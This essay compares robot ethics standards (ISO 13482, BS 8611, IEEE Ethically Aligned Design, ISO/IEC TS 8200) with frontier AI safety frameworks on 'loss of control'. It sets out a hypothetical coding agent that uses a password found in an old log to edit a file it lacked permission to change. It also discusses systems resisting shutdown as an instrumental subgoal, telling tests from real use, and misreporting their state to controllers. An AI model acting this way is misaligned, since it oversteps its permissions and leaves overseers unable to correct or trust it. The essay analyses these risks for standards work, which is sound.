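# Why early engineering ethics standards for autonomous systems rarely addressed loss of control

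## What is being compared, and what does loss of control mean?

Engineering ethics standards for autonomous systems are agreements among engineers, companies and public bodies on how to build machines and software that choose and carry out actions without step-by-step human instruction. The first appeared between about 2010 and 2020, as robots moved from factory cages into hospitals and homes. These standards cover physical injury, privacy, bias, deception and who is responsible for accidents. They contain much less about loss of control, which means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. From 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI models began to publish safety policies that treat loss of control as a risk to test for and guard against.

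Some of that difference may come from terminology, since a roboticist and an AI safety researcher can both use "loss of control" for events that have almost nothing in common. The documents also differ in who writes them and who has to follow them.

### Who wrote what, and when

ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, is a network of national standards bodies, one per country. It had about 164 members in 2012, according to ISO's *Consumers and Standards*. Its sister organisation, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), covers electrical technology, and a joint committee of the two handles information technology, including AI. The British Standards Institution (BSI) represents the United Kingdom in ISO and also publishes British standards. The IEEE Standards Association belongs to a professional society, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, so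 individual engineers and companies vote on its standards, rather than countries, as in ISO.

Research funders, including Britain's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) and the European Commission, addressed the same concerns through responsible research and innovation (RRI). Under this policy approach, researchers are expected to anticipate effects, reflect on aims, include the public and respond to what they learn. RRI applies to research projects, often years before there is a product to certify.

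The newest documents are frontier safety frameworks, in which a developer links the risks of its most capable models to tests, safeguards and decisions about development and release. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), 12 companies published or updated such a framework in 2025.

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 2010 | Two British research councils convene the workshop that drafts five "Principles of Robotics" |
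| 2013 | EPSRC adopts a framework for responsible innovation |
| 2014 | ISO publishes ISO 13482 on personal care robots; the EU's Horizon 2020 research programme begins, with RRI as a theme |
| 2016 | BSI publishes BS 8611, a guide to the ethical design of robots; the IEEE releases the first draft of *Ethically Aligned Design* |
| 2017 | The IEEE releases a second draft |
| 2019 | The IEEE publishes the finished first edition |
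| 2021 | The IEEE publishes IEEE 7000, a process for handling ethical concerns during system design |
| 2023 | ISO and IEC publish two AI management standards, 23894 and 42001; Anthropic and OpenAI publish frontier safety frameworks |
| 2024 | ISO and IEC publish TS 8200 on the controllability of AI systems; Google DeepMind publishes its framework |
| 2025 | Independent experts complete the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI |
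| 2026 | The second *International AI Safety Report* appears; EU rules on general-purpose AI become enforceable for new models |

The two traditions overlap in time, and publication dates can mislead because standards take a while to draft and tend to describe the technology of the years when they were drafted. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) points out that the two ISO/IEC standards of 2023 mainly address narrow AI, systems built for one kind of task. Experts had done most of the work on such standards before general-purpose models arrived.

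### How a consensus standard gets made

*Standards at a glance*, from the AI Standards Hub, describes six steps shared by ISO, BSI, the IEEE and the telecommunication body ITU: proposal, drafting, comment and voting, approval, publication, and periodic review. The details of these steps determine which subjects are included in standards.

At ISO, a national body usually proposes the project, and the relevant technical committee then holds a three-month vote. A simple majority of the committee's participating members must agree, and at least five must actively support the work and nominate experts for it. ISO says this step is meant to confirm that the world market wants the standard. A working group then writes the draft, and its members act as independent experts, without national instructions. Once the committee has settled the content, every national body may vote on the draft. It passes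 if two-thirds of the committee's participating members favour it and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are negative. A final yes-or-no vote follows under the same rule. ISO says the whole process takes about three years on average.

"Consensus" here has the formal meaning ISO gives it, which is general agreement in which no important interest group keeps opposing it on a substantive issue. It does not require unanimity.

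An IEEE project starts with a project authorization request, a form that sets out the title, scope, purpose and need. IEEE SA (2022) allows six months to more than three years for drafting and six months to more than a year for the ballot. IEEE SA's *Standards Board Operations Manual* limits any single interest category, such as producers or users, to a third of the balloting group. At least three-quarters of the group must return a ballot, and at least three-quarters of the votes must be approvals, not counting abstentions or objections without reasons. If 75 members of a 100-member group return ballots and five of them abstain, the draft needs 53 approvals out of 70.

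Another rule affects hazards that people notice late. Once a draft has reached 75% approval, new comments must concern passages that have changed, passages affected by those changes, or unresolved objections. The group handling comments may defer anything else to a future revision. If an engineer asked in the last round for a clause on machines that resist shutdown, the group could refuse without breaking the rules.

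None of this excludes speculative hazards as such. The IEEE has "trial-use" standards, valid for at most three years, for technologies too new to have settled practice, and ISO publishes technical reports, which need less agreement than full standards. But someone has to argue for including the subject at the start, and people with competing interests then have to agree on the wording.

### What force each document has

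A standard is voluntary until a regulator refers to it in law, which makes it mandatory in that jurisdiction. ISO 13482 contains requirements that an assessor can check a product against, while BS 8611 gives guidance. *Ethically Aligned Design* had even less force because the IEEE issued it as recommendations outside the balloting process. A funder's framework can bind grant recipients through the terms of their grants. A company policy binds the company that wrote it for as long as its managers keep it in place.

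European law adds two forms in between. A harmonised standard turns legal requirements into technical specifications, and European standards bodies write it at the Commission's request. If the EU's Official Journal lists the standard, a product that complies with it has a presumption of conformity. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the authorities then have to show that the product breaks the law, whereas otherwise the maker would have to show that it does not. The Commission has asked for such standards in ten areas, including human oversight, but the current work covers "high-risk" AI systems and leaves out general-purpose models.

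The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes the code for those models as a voluntary tool that helps companies comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Following the Code does not create a presumption of conformity. Article 55 of the Act, in the text hosted by the Future of Life Institute, lets providers of the riskiest models rely on a code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is published. No such standard is finished yet, so the Code serves in its place. The underlying rules will be enforced from August 2026 for new models and a year later for existing ones, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

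Company policies are also gradually becoming legal requirements. Signatories of the EU Code commit to adopting a safety framework, and California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to publish one. But the developer still writes the contents. This is very different from a consensus standard, which a manufacturer's engineers write together with customers, testers and academics.

### Four senses of one phrase

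People use "loss of control" for at least four kinds of failure:

1. Path deviation. A machine leaves the motion or path its controller commanded, as when a delivery robot slides down a wet ramp.
2. Failed handover. Control should pass between machine and operator, and the one who should take it does not, or does so too late.
3. Gradual delegation. People hand over so many decisions, and check so few of them, that they lose the ability to oversee the system.
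4. Resistance to correction. A system acts outside its operators' direction and resists or evades their attempts to correct it.

Path deviation is a matter of degree, and engineers measure it in centimetres and milliseconds. It ends when the machine stops or somebody cuts the power. A permanent injury is different from a permanent loss of control, because losing control for half a second can injure someone permanently.

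Failed handover also has a timescale, usually seconds. TS 8200, the ISO specification on controllability, covers the process and cost of transferring control (ISO, 2024). Controllability is the degree to which a person or other outside agent can observe a system's state, intervene in the system and take it over. A failed handover can kill someone, but it rarely leaves people unable to regain control of the machine.

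Gradual delegation is harder to date because no single moment marks it. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI had dropped by 6% three months after AI support was introduced. In a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, people were less likely to correct an AI system's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. These results suggest how loss of control could build up, though neither amounts to it. People can reverse much of this kind of loss by retraining staff and restoring checks, at least while someone still knows how to do the work. Once nobody does, or once an economy depends on the system from hour to hour, taking back control might cause more disruption than anyone will accept.

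AI safety researchers usually use "loss of control" to mean resistance to correction. The opposite of resistance is corrigibility, a system's readiness to let its operators shut it down or modify it. A resistant system might ignore one instruction, disable a monitor or, at the extreme, copy itself onto outside servers. Its own behaviour works against recovery, whereas a sliding robot does nothing to stop a person from switching it off. Resistance could therefore become irreversible quickly, while delegation would become irreversible slowly.

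Bengio and colleagues use *active* loss of control for roughly the fourth sense and *passive* loss of control for the third. Neither term covers path deviation or failed handover, which would fall under reliability in their scheme, if they came up at all.

### Two official definitions

Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as a situation in which one or more general-purpose AI systems come to "operate outside of ...", and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Their section on loss of control covers active scenarios and leaves most passive ones to a separate discussion of human autonomy. They name three conditions for an active scenario: the system has the capabilities to undermine control, it has a propensity to use them that way, and people deploy it where it has the opportunity. They also report that experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is.

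The EU Code, in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, describes loss of control as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". It then lists possible sources, including misalignment with human intent, deception, self-replication and resistance to having goals changed.

The definitions differ most clearly on permanence. Bengio and colleagues require the loss to be permanent or nearly so, since they also count control as lost if people could regain it only at extreme cost. The Code's drafters list "difficult or impossible to reverse" among the *contributing* characteristics of a systemic risk. The essential characteristics are that the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread its impact at scale. A provider could therefore have to assess a loss of control that its staff would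 repair within days, if the effects could spread widely before then.

The word "reliably" widens the Code's definition further. If a shutdown command works nine times in ten, people have already lost some control under the Code's wording, but not under the other definition until a system is actually outside their control. The definitions may also differ on whose control counts. If thieves steal a model and direct it themselves, the developer has lost control of it, but it is not outside *anyone's* control. The Code refers only to "humans", so a reader could argue either way about whether its definition covers this case.

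Gradual delegation fits the Code's opening words, since people who have forgotten how to run a process without a model can no longer easily shut the model down. But the sources of risk the drafters list are nearly all traits or behaviours of models, which suggests they were mainly thinking of models that resist control. The breadth of the definition matters in practice because signatories must consider loss of control whenever they identify systemic risks. Bengio and colleagues were describing evidence for policymakers, and their definition doesn't require anyone to file anything.

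Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, arrange other definitions by how permanent the loss must be. They place Bengio and colleagues at the permanent end, which slightly overstates that position because it also allows for control that could be regained at extreme cost. At the other end, a 2024 European Union text counts even temporary deviations from intended behaviour. The evaluation group Apollo Research falls in between and describes a spectrum. Carlucci and colleagues judge that neither SB 53 nor the EU Code defines the term completely enough to guide consistent oversight. Their own definition, for AI used inside a developer's company, adds a time limit, so control is lost when people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt AI-made changes in time to prevent serious harm.

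### A care robot and a coding agent

Suppose a robot is helping an elderly man from his bed to a chair. Halfway there, his carer says "stop", but the robot keeps moving.

If the motors received the command and the wheels slid on a wet floor, this is path deviation. If the carer grabbed the manual control while the robot was still in automatic mode, and the software ignored the input, it is a failed handover. If the care agency had come to trust the robot so completely that it no longer trained anyone to use the emergency switch, delegation has turned a small fault into a dangerous one. It is resistance to correction only if the robot's software registers the command, weighs it against finishing the transfer and carries on for the sake of the task. Even that might not be resistance, because a designer might have told the robot to complete a lift before stopping so as not to drop the man. An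 onlooker could not tell these cases apart. The likely causes belong to the first two senses, and somebody can almost always pull out the battery. Neither official definition would cover the robot unless it ran on a general-purpose model, and even then neither would cover a slide on a wet floor.

Suppose an AI coding agent at a software company is asked to make a failing test pass. The fix requires changing a settings file that the agent has no permission to edit. The agent finds an employee's password in an old log, uses it to edit the file, and reports that the test passes.

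Path deviation applies only as a metaphor, because nothing here moves. There was a failed handover, because the agent should have stopped and asked a person when it found that it lacked permission. Delegation may also have contributed, if reviewers had got used to approving the agent's changes without reading them. Carlucci and colleagues warn that control over a codebase can erode gradually in this way, without a single dramatic failure. The case best fits a mild form of the fourth sense. The agent evaded a restriction its operators had set, but it did so to finish their task and has not yet resisted anyone's attempt to correct it. We would learn more from whether it accepts the loss of the password or looks for another.

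The definitions classify the agent's behaviour differently. For Bengio and colleagues, it is not a loss of control, because the company can revoke the password and undo the edit in an afternoon. Under the EU Code, it is evidence that people could not reliably direct the model, and it would matter for compliance if the same behaviour could spread at scale. Carlucci and colleagues would ask how long the edit went unnoticed and what it changed in that time.

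## Which hazards did the ISO and British robot standards cover?

Robot safety standards developed from rules for presses, saws and conveyor belts, and they mainly cover machines that hit, crush or burn people. ISO 12100 (2010) sets out the general method for assessing and reducing risk, and the standards for particular kinds of robot build on it. BSI extended the method to psychological and social harm in 2016, and in 2024 ISO and IEC published a specification on taking over control from an AI system.

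### Stopping and limiting a robot

Under ISO 12100, a designer first defines what the machine is for and who will be near it, then lists the hazards, estimates the risk from each and decides whether that risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the designer must first try to remove the hazard by changing the design, then use guards and protective devices, and rely on warnings only for any remaining risk. An emergency stop supplements the guards. It must halt the dangerous movement as quickly as possible without creating a new hazard, and resetting the button must not restart the machine.

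ISO 10218 applies this method to industrial robots. A good part of the contents list of ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* (2025), which replaced the 2011 edition, concerns stopping. A person triggers an emergency stop, while a safety device such as a light curtain triggers a protective stop. The new "normal stop" is for ending ordinary work. According to IBF Solutions, a machine-safety consultancy, it should halt the robot without dropping the load and give workers less reason to misuse the emergency stop. Other clauses cover limits on speed, range of motion, stopping time and stopping distance, and on force where a robot works beside people. Another covers a single point of control, so that nobody at a distant console can start an arm while a technician is guiding it from close by. ANSI, the American standards body, lists cybersecurity among the additions, but only as far as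 it affects the safety of industrial robots.

An annex in ÚNMS SR's *Robotics* (2025), the Slovak standards office's edition of the same text, matches each requirement of EU machinery law with clauses of the standard. The requirement on "risks of uncontrolled movements" sounds close to loss of control, but its matching clauses are headed position holding, hazardous energy and maintenance. These headings suggest the drafters had in mind an arm that sags when its brake fails or jerks when somebody releases stored pressure.

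The scope statement in ISO's *Robotics* (2025) excludes robots for homes and hospitals from ISO 10218. Some of these fall under ISO 13482, which covers mobile servant robots, robots that physically assist people and robots that carry them, but not toys or medical robots. *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle, Webb and colleagues, 2020) lists some of the hazards in ISO 13482: battery charging, robot motion, people failing to notice the robot, and "incorrect autonomous decisions and actions".

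That last class is unusual because it can occur without a broken part or a careless operator. A robot that fetches medicine may pick the wrong bottle while every motor and sensor works as designed. The designer has to keep the risk from such mistakes acceptable, either by making the decision more reliable or by limiting the harm a wrong one can do. The limits are much the same as in a factory: emergency and protective stops, and restrictions on speed, force and the space the robot may enter. This approach assumes that the stop works whatever the robot has decided, which was reasonable for a care robot of 2014 because a designer could wire the stop circuit separately from the planning software. The class therefore covers a robot that decides badly but can still be stopped, and nobody had to consider a robot that could also decide what to do about the stop.

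Car engineers use "controllability" in yet another sense. In ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, it means the ability of the driver, or of other people involved, to avoid harm by reacting in time when something fails. Engineers grade it from C0 to C3, then combine the grade with how severe the injury would be and how often the driving situation arises. This gives an integrity level from A to D, where D requires the most rigorous engineering. A fault that could kill, in a situation drivers meet all the time, gets level D if fewer than 90% of drivers could cope with it, but only level B if at least 99% could. The grade depends on people's reactions, whereas controllability in AI standards is a property of the system.

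### BS 8611 and ethical harm

Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics in Bristol, argues in *Ethical standards in Robotics and AI* (2019) that every safety standard is implicitly ethical because it rests on the principle that products should do no harm. An explicit ethical standard addresses stated ethical concerns. Winfield calls BS 8611 almost certainly the first explicit ethical standard in robotics. It appeared on 30 April 2016, according to BSI's *Robots and robotic devices* (2016).

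BSI's definitions follow the pattern used in machine safety. An ethical harm is "anything likely to compromise psychological and/or societal and environmental well-being", which includes embarrassment, anxiety and addiction. An ethical hazard is a potential source of such harm. An ethical risk is the probability of the harm, given how often and how severely people are exposed to the hazard. This wording is slightly odd, because in ordinary risk assessment severity describes the harm, not the exposure.

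The document centres on a table of 20 hazards in four groups, with suggestions for reducing each risk and checking that the remedy works.

| Group | Hazards include |
|---|---|
| Societal | Loss of trust, deception, treating robots as human, loss of privacy, disrespect for cultural diversity, robot addiction, loss of employment |
| Application | Misuse, unsuitable use, dehumanisation, a robot's inappropriate trust in a human, self-learning systems that exceed their remit |
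| Commercial and financial | Confusion over legal responsibility and authority, unequal access, lack of informed consent, learning by robots with some autonomy |
| Environmental | Neglect of the environment in making robots and in operating them |

BS 8611 is guidance, and a manufacturer cannot claim to comply with it. MachineBuilding.net (2017), in *BS 8611:2016, ethical design and application of robots*, also reports that the foreword excludes "non-embodied autonomous systems". The document therefore does not cover chatbots or coding agents.

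Two entries in the table come close to the subject of control. Perlongo (2016), in *Do no harm, don't discriminate*, singles out self-learning systems exceeding their remits as a hazard that could have come from fiction. BSI's more modest advice on learning robots sorts learning into three classes (learning about the environment, improving performance and changing strategy) and recommends that designers and operators be able to identify how each robot has changed. This would help an operator notice that one of ten identical robots had started to behave differently. The advice on identifying changes does not establish whether that robot would allow the change to be reversed.

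The other entry is a robot's inappropriate "trust" in a human. The listed risk is "malign or inadequate human control", and the suggested remedy is a model of appropriate human control and a design that lets the robot reach a safe state. The danger here comes from the person in charge. If a thief tells a care robot to unlock the front door, the robot should not simply obey. The remedy is sensible for that case, but it is in tension with corrigibility, because a robot that can judge some human commands inappropriate has a reason to refuse them. An engineer following this advice would need to decide whose stop command the robot must accept without judging it.

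MachineBuilding.net mentions two further ideas from the document. One is an "ethical verification system" that runs independently of the robot's main control system and monitors its actions. This could catch a robot that had gone beyond its instructions, provided that the robot could not interfere with the monitor. The other is a general rule that a robot's ethical risk should be no higher than that of a human operator doing the same thing. This comparison works for tasks such as lifting a patient or reading someone's letters, but it gives little guidance on acts with no human equivalent, such as a program copying itself to another machine.

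BSI withdrew the 2016 edition in March 2023 and replaced it. According to BSI (2023), the revision updated the table of hazards, the ethical guidelines in Clause 5, and verification and validation in Clause 7 to help users identify ethical risks better. The project page for BSI's *BS 8611 Robots and robotic devices* says the standard was revised because new types of robot had arrived. The page also warns that the proposed remedies may not be sufficient for all scenarios.

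The newer list appears to include "loss of human control", but it is hard to tell from a hazard's name how engineers will understand it. *EHAZOP* (Menon, Rainer and colleagues, 2024) adapted an industrial hazard-analysis technique to ethical hazards and tried it on Ari, a humanoid robot with a touchscreen. Participants examined one of the robot's functions at a time, such as detecting that its user might be lonely and offering to set up a video call. They asked what would happen if the robot did this more than the user expected, or with more autonomy than the user realised, and labelled the results with hazards from BS 8611 where they could. They used "loss of human control" for a user who can't concentrate because the robot keeps interrupting, and "loss of human autonomy" for a user who gradually loses the ability to start a video call without help.

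The participants also asked what would happen if the robot did the opposite of what the user expected. They answered that the user would stop trusting it, that its ideas about company might clash with the user's culture, and that the user's mental associations with socialising might change. The trial had only five participants, who were the authors themselves and ran short of time, so it cannot show how engineers in general read the standard. Still, they were looking for hazards with "loss of human control" on the list in front of them, and their published results do not mention a robot that refuses correction.

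### A risk assessment for a robot teddy bear

*RoboTed* (Winfield and Winkle, 2020) works through a complete ethical risk assessment for a fictional toy bear. RoboTed recognises its owner's face, responds to hugs, tells stories, sings, crawls and shuffles. It has cameras for eyes and uses a cloud chatbot for conversation. Parents can also use it as a child minder, watching, listening and speaking through the bear. The assessment lists 13 hazards and grades how likely each risk is.

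| Hazard | What could happen | Likelihood | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tripping | Someone falls over the crawling bear | Medium | Make the crawling audible |
| Battery overheating | The battery or charger catches fire | Medium | Use lower-risk rechargeable batteries |
| Addiction | The child plays obsessively and neglects family | Medium | Have the bear "need to sleep" |
| Deception | The child believes the bear has feelings for her | Medium | Keep the chatbot from using language that suggests feelings |
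| Over-trust by the child | She can't tell whether her parents are listening | High | Signal child-minder mode and use the parents' own voices |
| Over-trust by parents | They come to rely on the child minder | High | Remove the function |
| Uncanny valley | The child finds the bear frightening | Low | Use a cartoon voice and hold early trials with children |
| Weak security | Hackers reach the sensors and controls | High | Strong encryption and passwords |
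| Loss of privacy | Someone steals images and recordings of the child | Medium | Delete personal data immediately after use |
| Lack of transparency | Nobody can reconstruct an accident | High | Build in a secure data logger |
| Unsustainable materials | The bear uses high-carbon materials | Medium | Source materials sustainably and avoid plastics |
| Unrepairability | Faults cut short the bear's life | Medium | Use replaceable parts, especially the battery |
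| Unrecyclability | Old bears end up in landfill | Medium | Design for recycling |

None of these hazards concerns a bear that people can no longer correct. Weak security could let a hacker take control of the bear, but a person would still be directing it. Parents who trust the child-minder function too much hand over supervision, which is a small domestic case of gradual delegation. Winfield and Winkle thought this dangerous enough to remove the function altogether. The data logger would help investigators after an accident but would not help anyone intervene during one.

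Leaving out resistance to shutdown seems right for RoboTed, which crawls slowly and has a battery that a parent can remove. The case is even stronger for Purrble, a real plush toy assessed in *Ethical Risk Assessment for Social Robots*, an extended version of the work by Winfield, van Maris and colleagues. Purrble helps children calm down by vibrating like an anxious heartbeat until they soothe it. Its "AI" is a counter that gains a point when a child touches its back and loses 20 when the toy is upside down. It has no network connection and its software cannot change, so a designer has no reason to assess whether it might resist shutdown.

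The assessment also shows that the method allows teams to add hazards missing from BSI's 2016 list. Winfield and Winkle added several, including weak security and the lack of data logs, and they stress that the result depends on how critically and creatively the team asks what could go wrong. A team assessing a more capable machine could have added resistance to correction in the same way, but estimating its likelihood would have been much harder. Winfield and Winkle already found psychological risks difficult to quantify because there were no agreed measures.

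### Taking over from an AI system: ISO/IEC TS 8200

Among the ISO texts, TS 8200 comes closest to addressing loss of control in the AI safety sense. It is a technical specification, so it needed less agreement than a full standard. It applies to any organisation that develops or uses AI systems, whether or not those systems have bodies.

ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024) uses "control" to mean monitoring a system's output, comparing it with the expected output and correcting any difference. A *controller* is an authorised human or another external agent, and a *control point* is a part of the system's interface where the controller can act, such as a switch or a software function. ISO/IEC 23894, the standard on AI risk management, uses "control" more broadly, for an organisation's ability to influence or restrict sources of risk.

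Suppose a remote operator is supervising a care robot as it lifts a man, and the carer at the bedside wants to take over. The operator releases the control points for the arms and wheels, and the carer takes them up, perhaps with a confirmation on the robot's screen. ISO and IEC call these steps disengagement and engagement, and together they make up a *transfer of control*. The transfer changes who can command the robot but doesn't itself give it a new command. When the carer then tells the robot to lower the man into his chair, the *cost of control* includes the time and energy this takes and any side effects, so if he hangs in the sling for four seconds, that counts too. There can also be uncertainty on both sides, for example if the carer doesn't know how much weight the arms are holding, and designers should try to remove or reduce it.

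A *safe state* is one that neither has nor leads to "unwanted consequences or loss of control". Every other state is unsafe, including any uncertain state, so operators who don't know what their system is doing cannot call it safe. The definition of a safe state was already in ISO/IEC's draft of December 2023. The published specification defines 31 terms, but "loss of control" is not one of them. The nearest is the *out of control state*, an unsafe state in which the system "cannot listen for or execute feasible control instructions". The examples of causes are interrupted communication, limited resources, security and "system defection", which probably means a defect rather than a system changing sides.

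The word "cannot" in this definition fits a robot that is unable to receive an instruction because its radio link is broken. It fits less well a system that resists correction, which could receive the instruction and carry it out but does something else. One could read the definition to cover any failure to execute an instruction, and the list of causes is explicitly open-ended. But all the examples, with the possible exception of "defection", describe something that interferes with an otherwise obedient machine.

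The same assumption appears in the two conditions that ISO and IEC set for controllability. The system must represent its states well enough for the controller to control it, and it must be able to accept and execute the controller's instructions, so that its state changes. Both are achievable for a robot with a handful of states such as idle, moving and lifting. ISO and IEC recommend that designers choose states that last long enough to test and that qualified people can observe through logs or debugging tools. If a system misreports what it is doing, though, the first condition could seem to hold when it doesn't, and a controller who reads "idle" on the screen would have no reason to intervene.

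The specification could still be useful against a system that resists control, provided the designer puts the control points beyond that system's reach. ISO and IEC treat a controllable AI system as two systems joined together, one that performs the AI functions and another that provides the controllability. The AI system "does not control itself", and the control comes from outside. For example, if a carer can cut power to the motors through a relay that the robot's software cannot reach, the takeover doesn't require the software to cooperate. But the two general conditions don't require control points to be out of the AI system's reach, and a function inside the AI software can count as a control point just as a physical switch can.

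ISO and IEC do not require the controller to be a person. They allow an external agent to use reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, to work out how to control the system. A company could therefore make one AI system controllable by placing another over it, but it would then have to ask the same questions about the second system.

The contents list also has a clause on controllability levels and extra requirements for systems that continue to learn while in use. A final clause covers verification and validation, including retrospective validation and functional tests of controllability, and two annexes give sample reports. A functional test is good evidence about a brake, because a brake works the same way whether or not it is being tested. If a system could tell a test from real use, a successful takeover in the laboratory would be weaker evidence that operators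 could take over later.

### Which of the four senses do these texts reach?

| Text | Path deviation | Failed handover | Gradual delegation | Resistance to correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 12100, 10218 and 13482 | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| ISO 26262 | Yes | Yes, through the driver's reaction | No | No |
| BS 8611 | Left to safety standards | Partly, as inadequate human control | Partly, for individual users | Only as systems exceeding their remit |
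| ISO/IEC TS 8200 | Partly | Yes | No | Only on a broad reading of "cannot" |

How well BS 8611 covers gradual delegation depends on scale. Its hazards of addiction, dependence and loss of autonomy all concern one person who comes to rely on one robot. An agency that has stopped training its carers to lift patients also depends on its robots, but assessing each user separately will not reveal this.

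Of these texts, only TS 8200 clearly applies to the coding agent that used an employee's password to edit a forbidden file. The agent's developers could list the control points, such as file permissions, access keys and the command that ends the session, and then test whether a supervisor can use them. Even if every test passed, the agent would still have a password that nobody had listed, and could use it to restore access that a supervisor had revoked.

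## What did the IEEE write about loss of control, and what became of it?

Less than eight months after BSI published BS 8611, a committee of IEEE volunteers wrote directly about AI systems that resist correction. Their chapter covered artificial general intelligence (AGI), which matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks, and superintelligence, which would far exceed them. It appeared in the 2016 and 2017 drafts of *Ethically Aligned Design* but not in the finished edition of 2019. The drafts also inspired a series of technical standards, one of which, on fail-safe design, covers part of what the committee had asked for.

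### The 2016 chapter on AGI

The IEEE released the first draft on 13 December 2016 and took comments until March 2017. Winfield (2016), who co-chaired one of the committees, describes a demanding schedule of telephone meetings and an in-person meeting in The Hague in August 2016. He compares the draft to the Requests for Comments in which engineers defined the internet. More than 100 experts took part, according to the IEEE. Eight committees each wrote a chapter of issues and "candidate recommendations", and the organisers expected some of this material to go into formal standards.

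The chapter on artificial general intelligence in the IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* (2016) takes up seven of 136 pages. The committee argued that unintended behaviour becomes more dangerous as systems become more capable, and traced much of the danger to the objective function, the numerical score a system tries to maximise. If designers specify it wrongly or imprecisely, a system can score well while doing something nobody wanted. The committee took three examples from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues. A system might seek control of the channel that delivers its reward, fail in conditions unlike those of its training, or try dangerous actions in order to learn.

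The committee then made a claim that does not appear in the robot standards. Citing the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, they wrote that sufficiently capable systems will probably adopt "convergent instrumental subgoals" by default, such as acquiring resources and preserving themselves, unless the objective function discourages this. These subgoals are useful for almost any final goal. For example, a robot whose only goal is to deliver medicine cannot do so once it is switched off, so if it plans well enough, it has a reason to keep people away from the switch, even without fear or a desire to live.

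The argument assumes a machine that understands what the switch does and can plan around it, which the care robots of 2016 were far from able to do. But it also shows a gap in ISO 13482, which lists "incorrect autonomous decisions" as a hazard. If the robot's objective is only about medicine, keeping people away from the switch is a *correct* decision by that objective. The mistake was the designer's choice of objective, which may have been made years earlier.

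The committee recommended that every AI research team pursue five goals:

1. Contribute to research on known safety problems, such as those Amodei and colleagues describe.
2. Make systems transparent, so that operators can follow their reasoning. Teams should understand a system well enough to know that it will avoid these failures even after a rapid gain in capability, or after a move from a small test environment to the wider world.
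3. Build secure environments for developing and testing potentially unsafe systems. This includes "boxing", which means confining a system so that it has little contact with anything outside.
4. Make systems fail gracefully when they meet hostile inputs, unfamiliar data or a sudden change in their own abilities.
5. Make systems corrigible.

For the fifth goal, the committee used the definition of corrigibility from a 2015 paper by Nate Soares and colleagues. Under this definition, a corrigible system accepts shutdown and modification, and ideally helps its operators carry them out. This help matters when shutdown is complicated. For example, if a coding agent has started a dozen jobs on other machines, ending its session leaves those jobs running. A corrigible agent would tell its operators where they are.

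This goes further than TS 8200 did eight years later, because the committee wanted a system that would be inclined to accept instructions as well as able to. But TS 8200 includes functional tests, and the committee offered no test for corrigibility. It referred readers to research papers, which was probably all it could do in 2016, since nobody had an established way to measure corrigibility.

### Safe by design

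The committee also warned that adding safety to a capable system late in its development may be difficult. It compared AI development with evolution, which produced brains by hill climbing, a search that makes small changes and keeps the ones that work. Brains are hard to understand, and reworking one so that people could trust it with unchecked power would be a very hard engineering problem. An AI system produced by pure brute-force search might be just as hard to align with its operators' interests. At the other extreme, the committee imagined perfectly rational and understandable systems, and it expected real ones to fall in between.

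The committee's other comparison comes from programming. The designers of the C language marked the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing the text's length at the start. This saved memory and made code elegant, but it also made C programs vulnerable to buffer overflows, in which data spills past the space reserved for it in a way attackers can exploit. Such attacks were still among the most common and damaging in 2016. The committee thought C's designers could perhaps have avoided the problem if they had considered security, and it advised AI teams to choose a development method that would produce systems they could easily align.

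Few developers of the most capable models have followed this advice, at least if it means avoiding methods that produce opaque systems. These models are large neural networks trained by gradient descent, which the committee gave as an example of hill climbing.

The committee proposed the heuristic that dangerous systems should be "safe by design", so that if everything goes to plan, no further precautions are necessary. A system that has strong incentives to manipulate its operators, but cannot do so because its developers have restricted what it can do, would not count as safe by design. The committee still wanted boxes, tripwires, monitors and limits on actions, but as "fail-safes rather than as a first line of defense".

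This order matches ISO 12100, which puts removing a hazard before adding guards. But a machine designer usually knows how to remove a hazard, for instance by rounding a sharp edge or using a weaker motor. The committee wanted developers to remove an incentive, and could point only to early research on how to do that.

The coding agent that used an employee's password to edit a forbidden file would fail the committee's test. Its developers had relied on file permissions as the first line of defence against something it otherwise had reason to do. Once the agent got around the permissions, nothing in its own design held it back.

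### Review boards and the people in charge

The committee asked organisations that were trying to create very capable systems to set up review boards like those in medicine and social science, made up of impartial experts, and to involve them from the start of each project. According to the IEEE, Google DeepMind and a smaller company, Lucid AI, already had such boards. The committee also asked each organisation to decide in advance which events would trigger a special review. It suggested three: a system dramatically outperforms expectations, improves itself rapidly, or exhibits a failure of corrigibility.

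The committee noted that cognitive biases can make researchers underestimate the dangers of their own work. This is a good reason to set the triggers early, because a team that has just had a surprising success is badly placed to decide whether the surprise is worrying. For the triggers to work, the team has to write down in advance what performance it expects, choose a measure of self-improvement, and have a way to notice a failure of corrigibility before it becomes serious. The committee hoped that the industry would develop standards for the boards, perhaps through groups like the Partnership on AI, an association founded by technology companies. The triggers resemble the capability thresholds that developers adopted from 2023, but the triggers called for a review and did not specify stronger safeguards or a halt.

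The committee also recommended designs that lead to good outcomes "regardless of the moral fortitude of the research team", because a team with a highly capable system would face large temptations. This is hard to reconcile with corrigibility, since dishonest operators could modify a fully corrigible system to serve their own ends. BSI raised a smaller version of the problem when it warned against robots that trust the wrong person.

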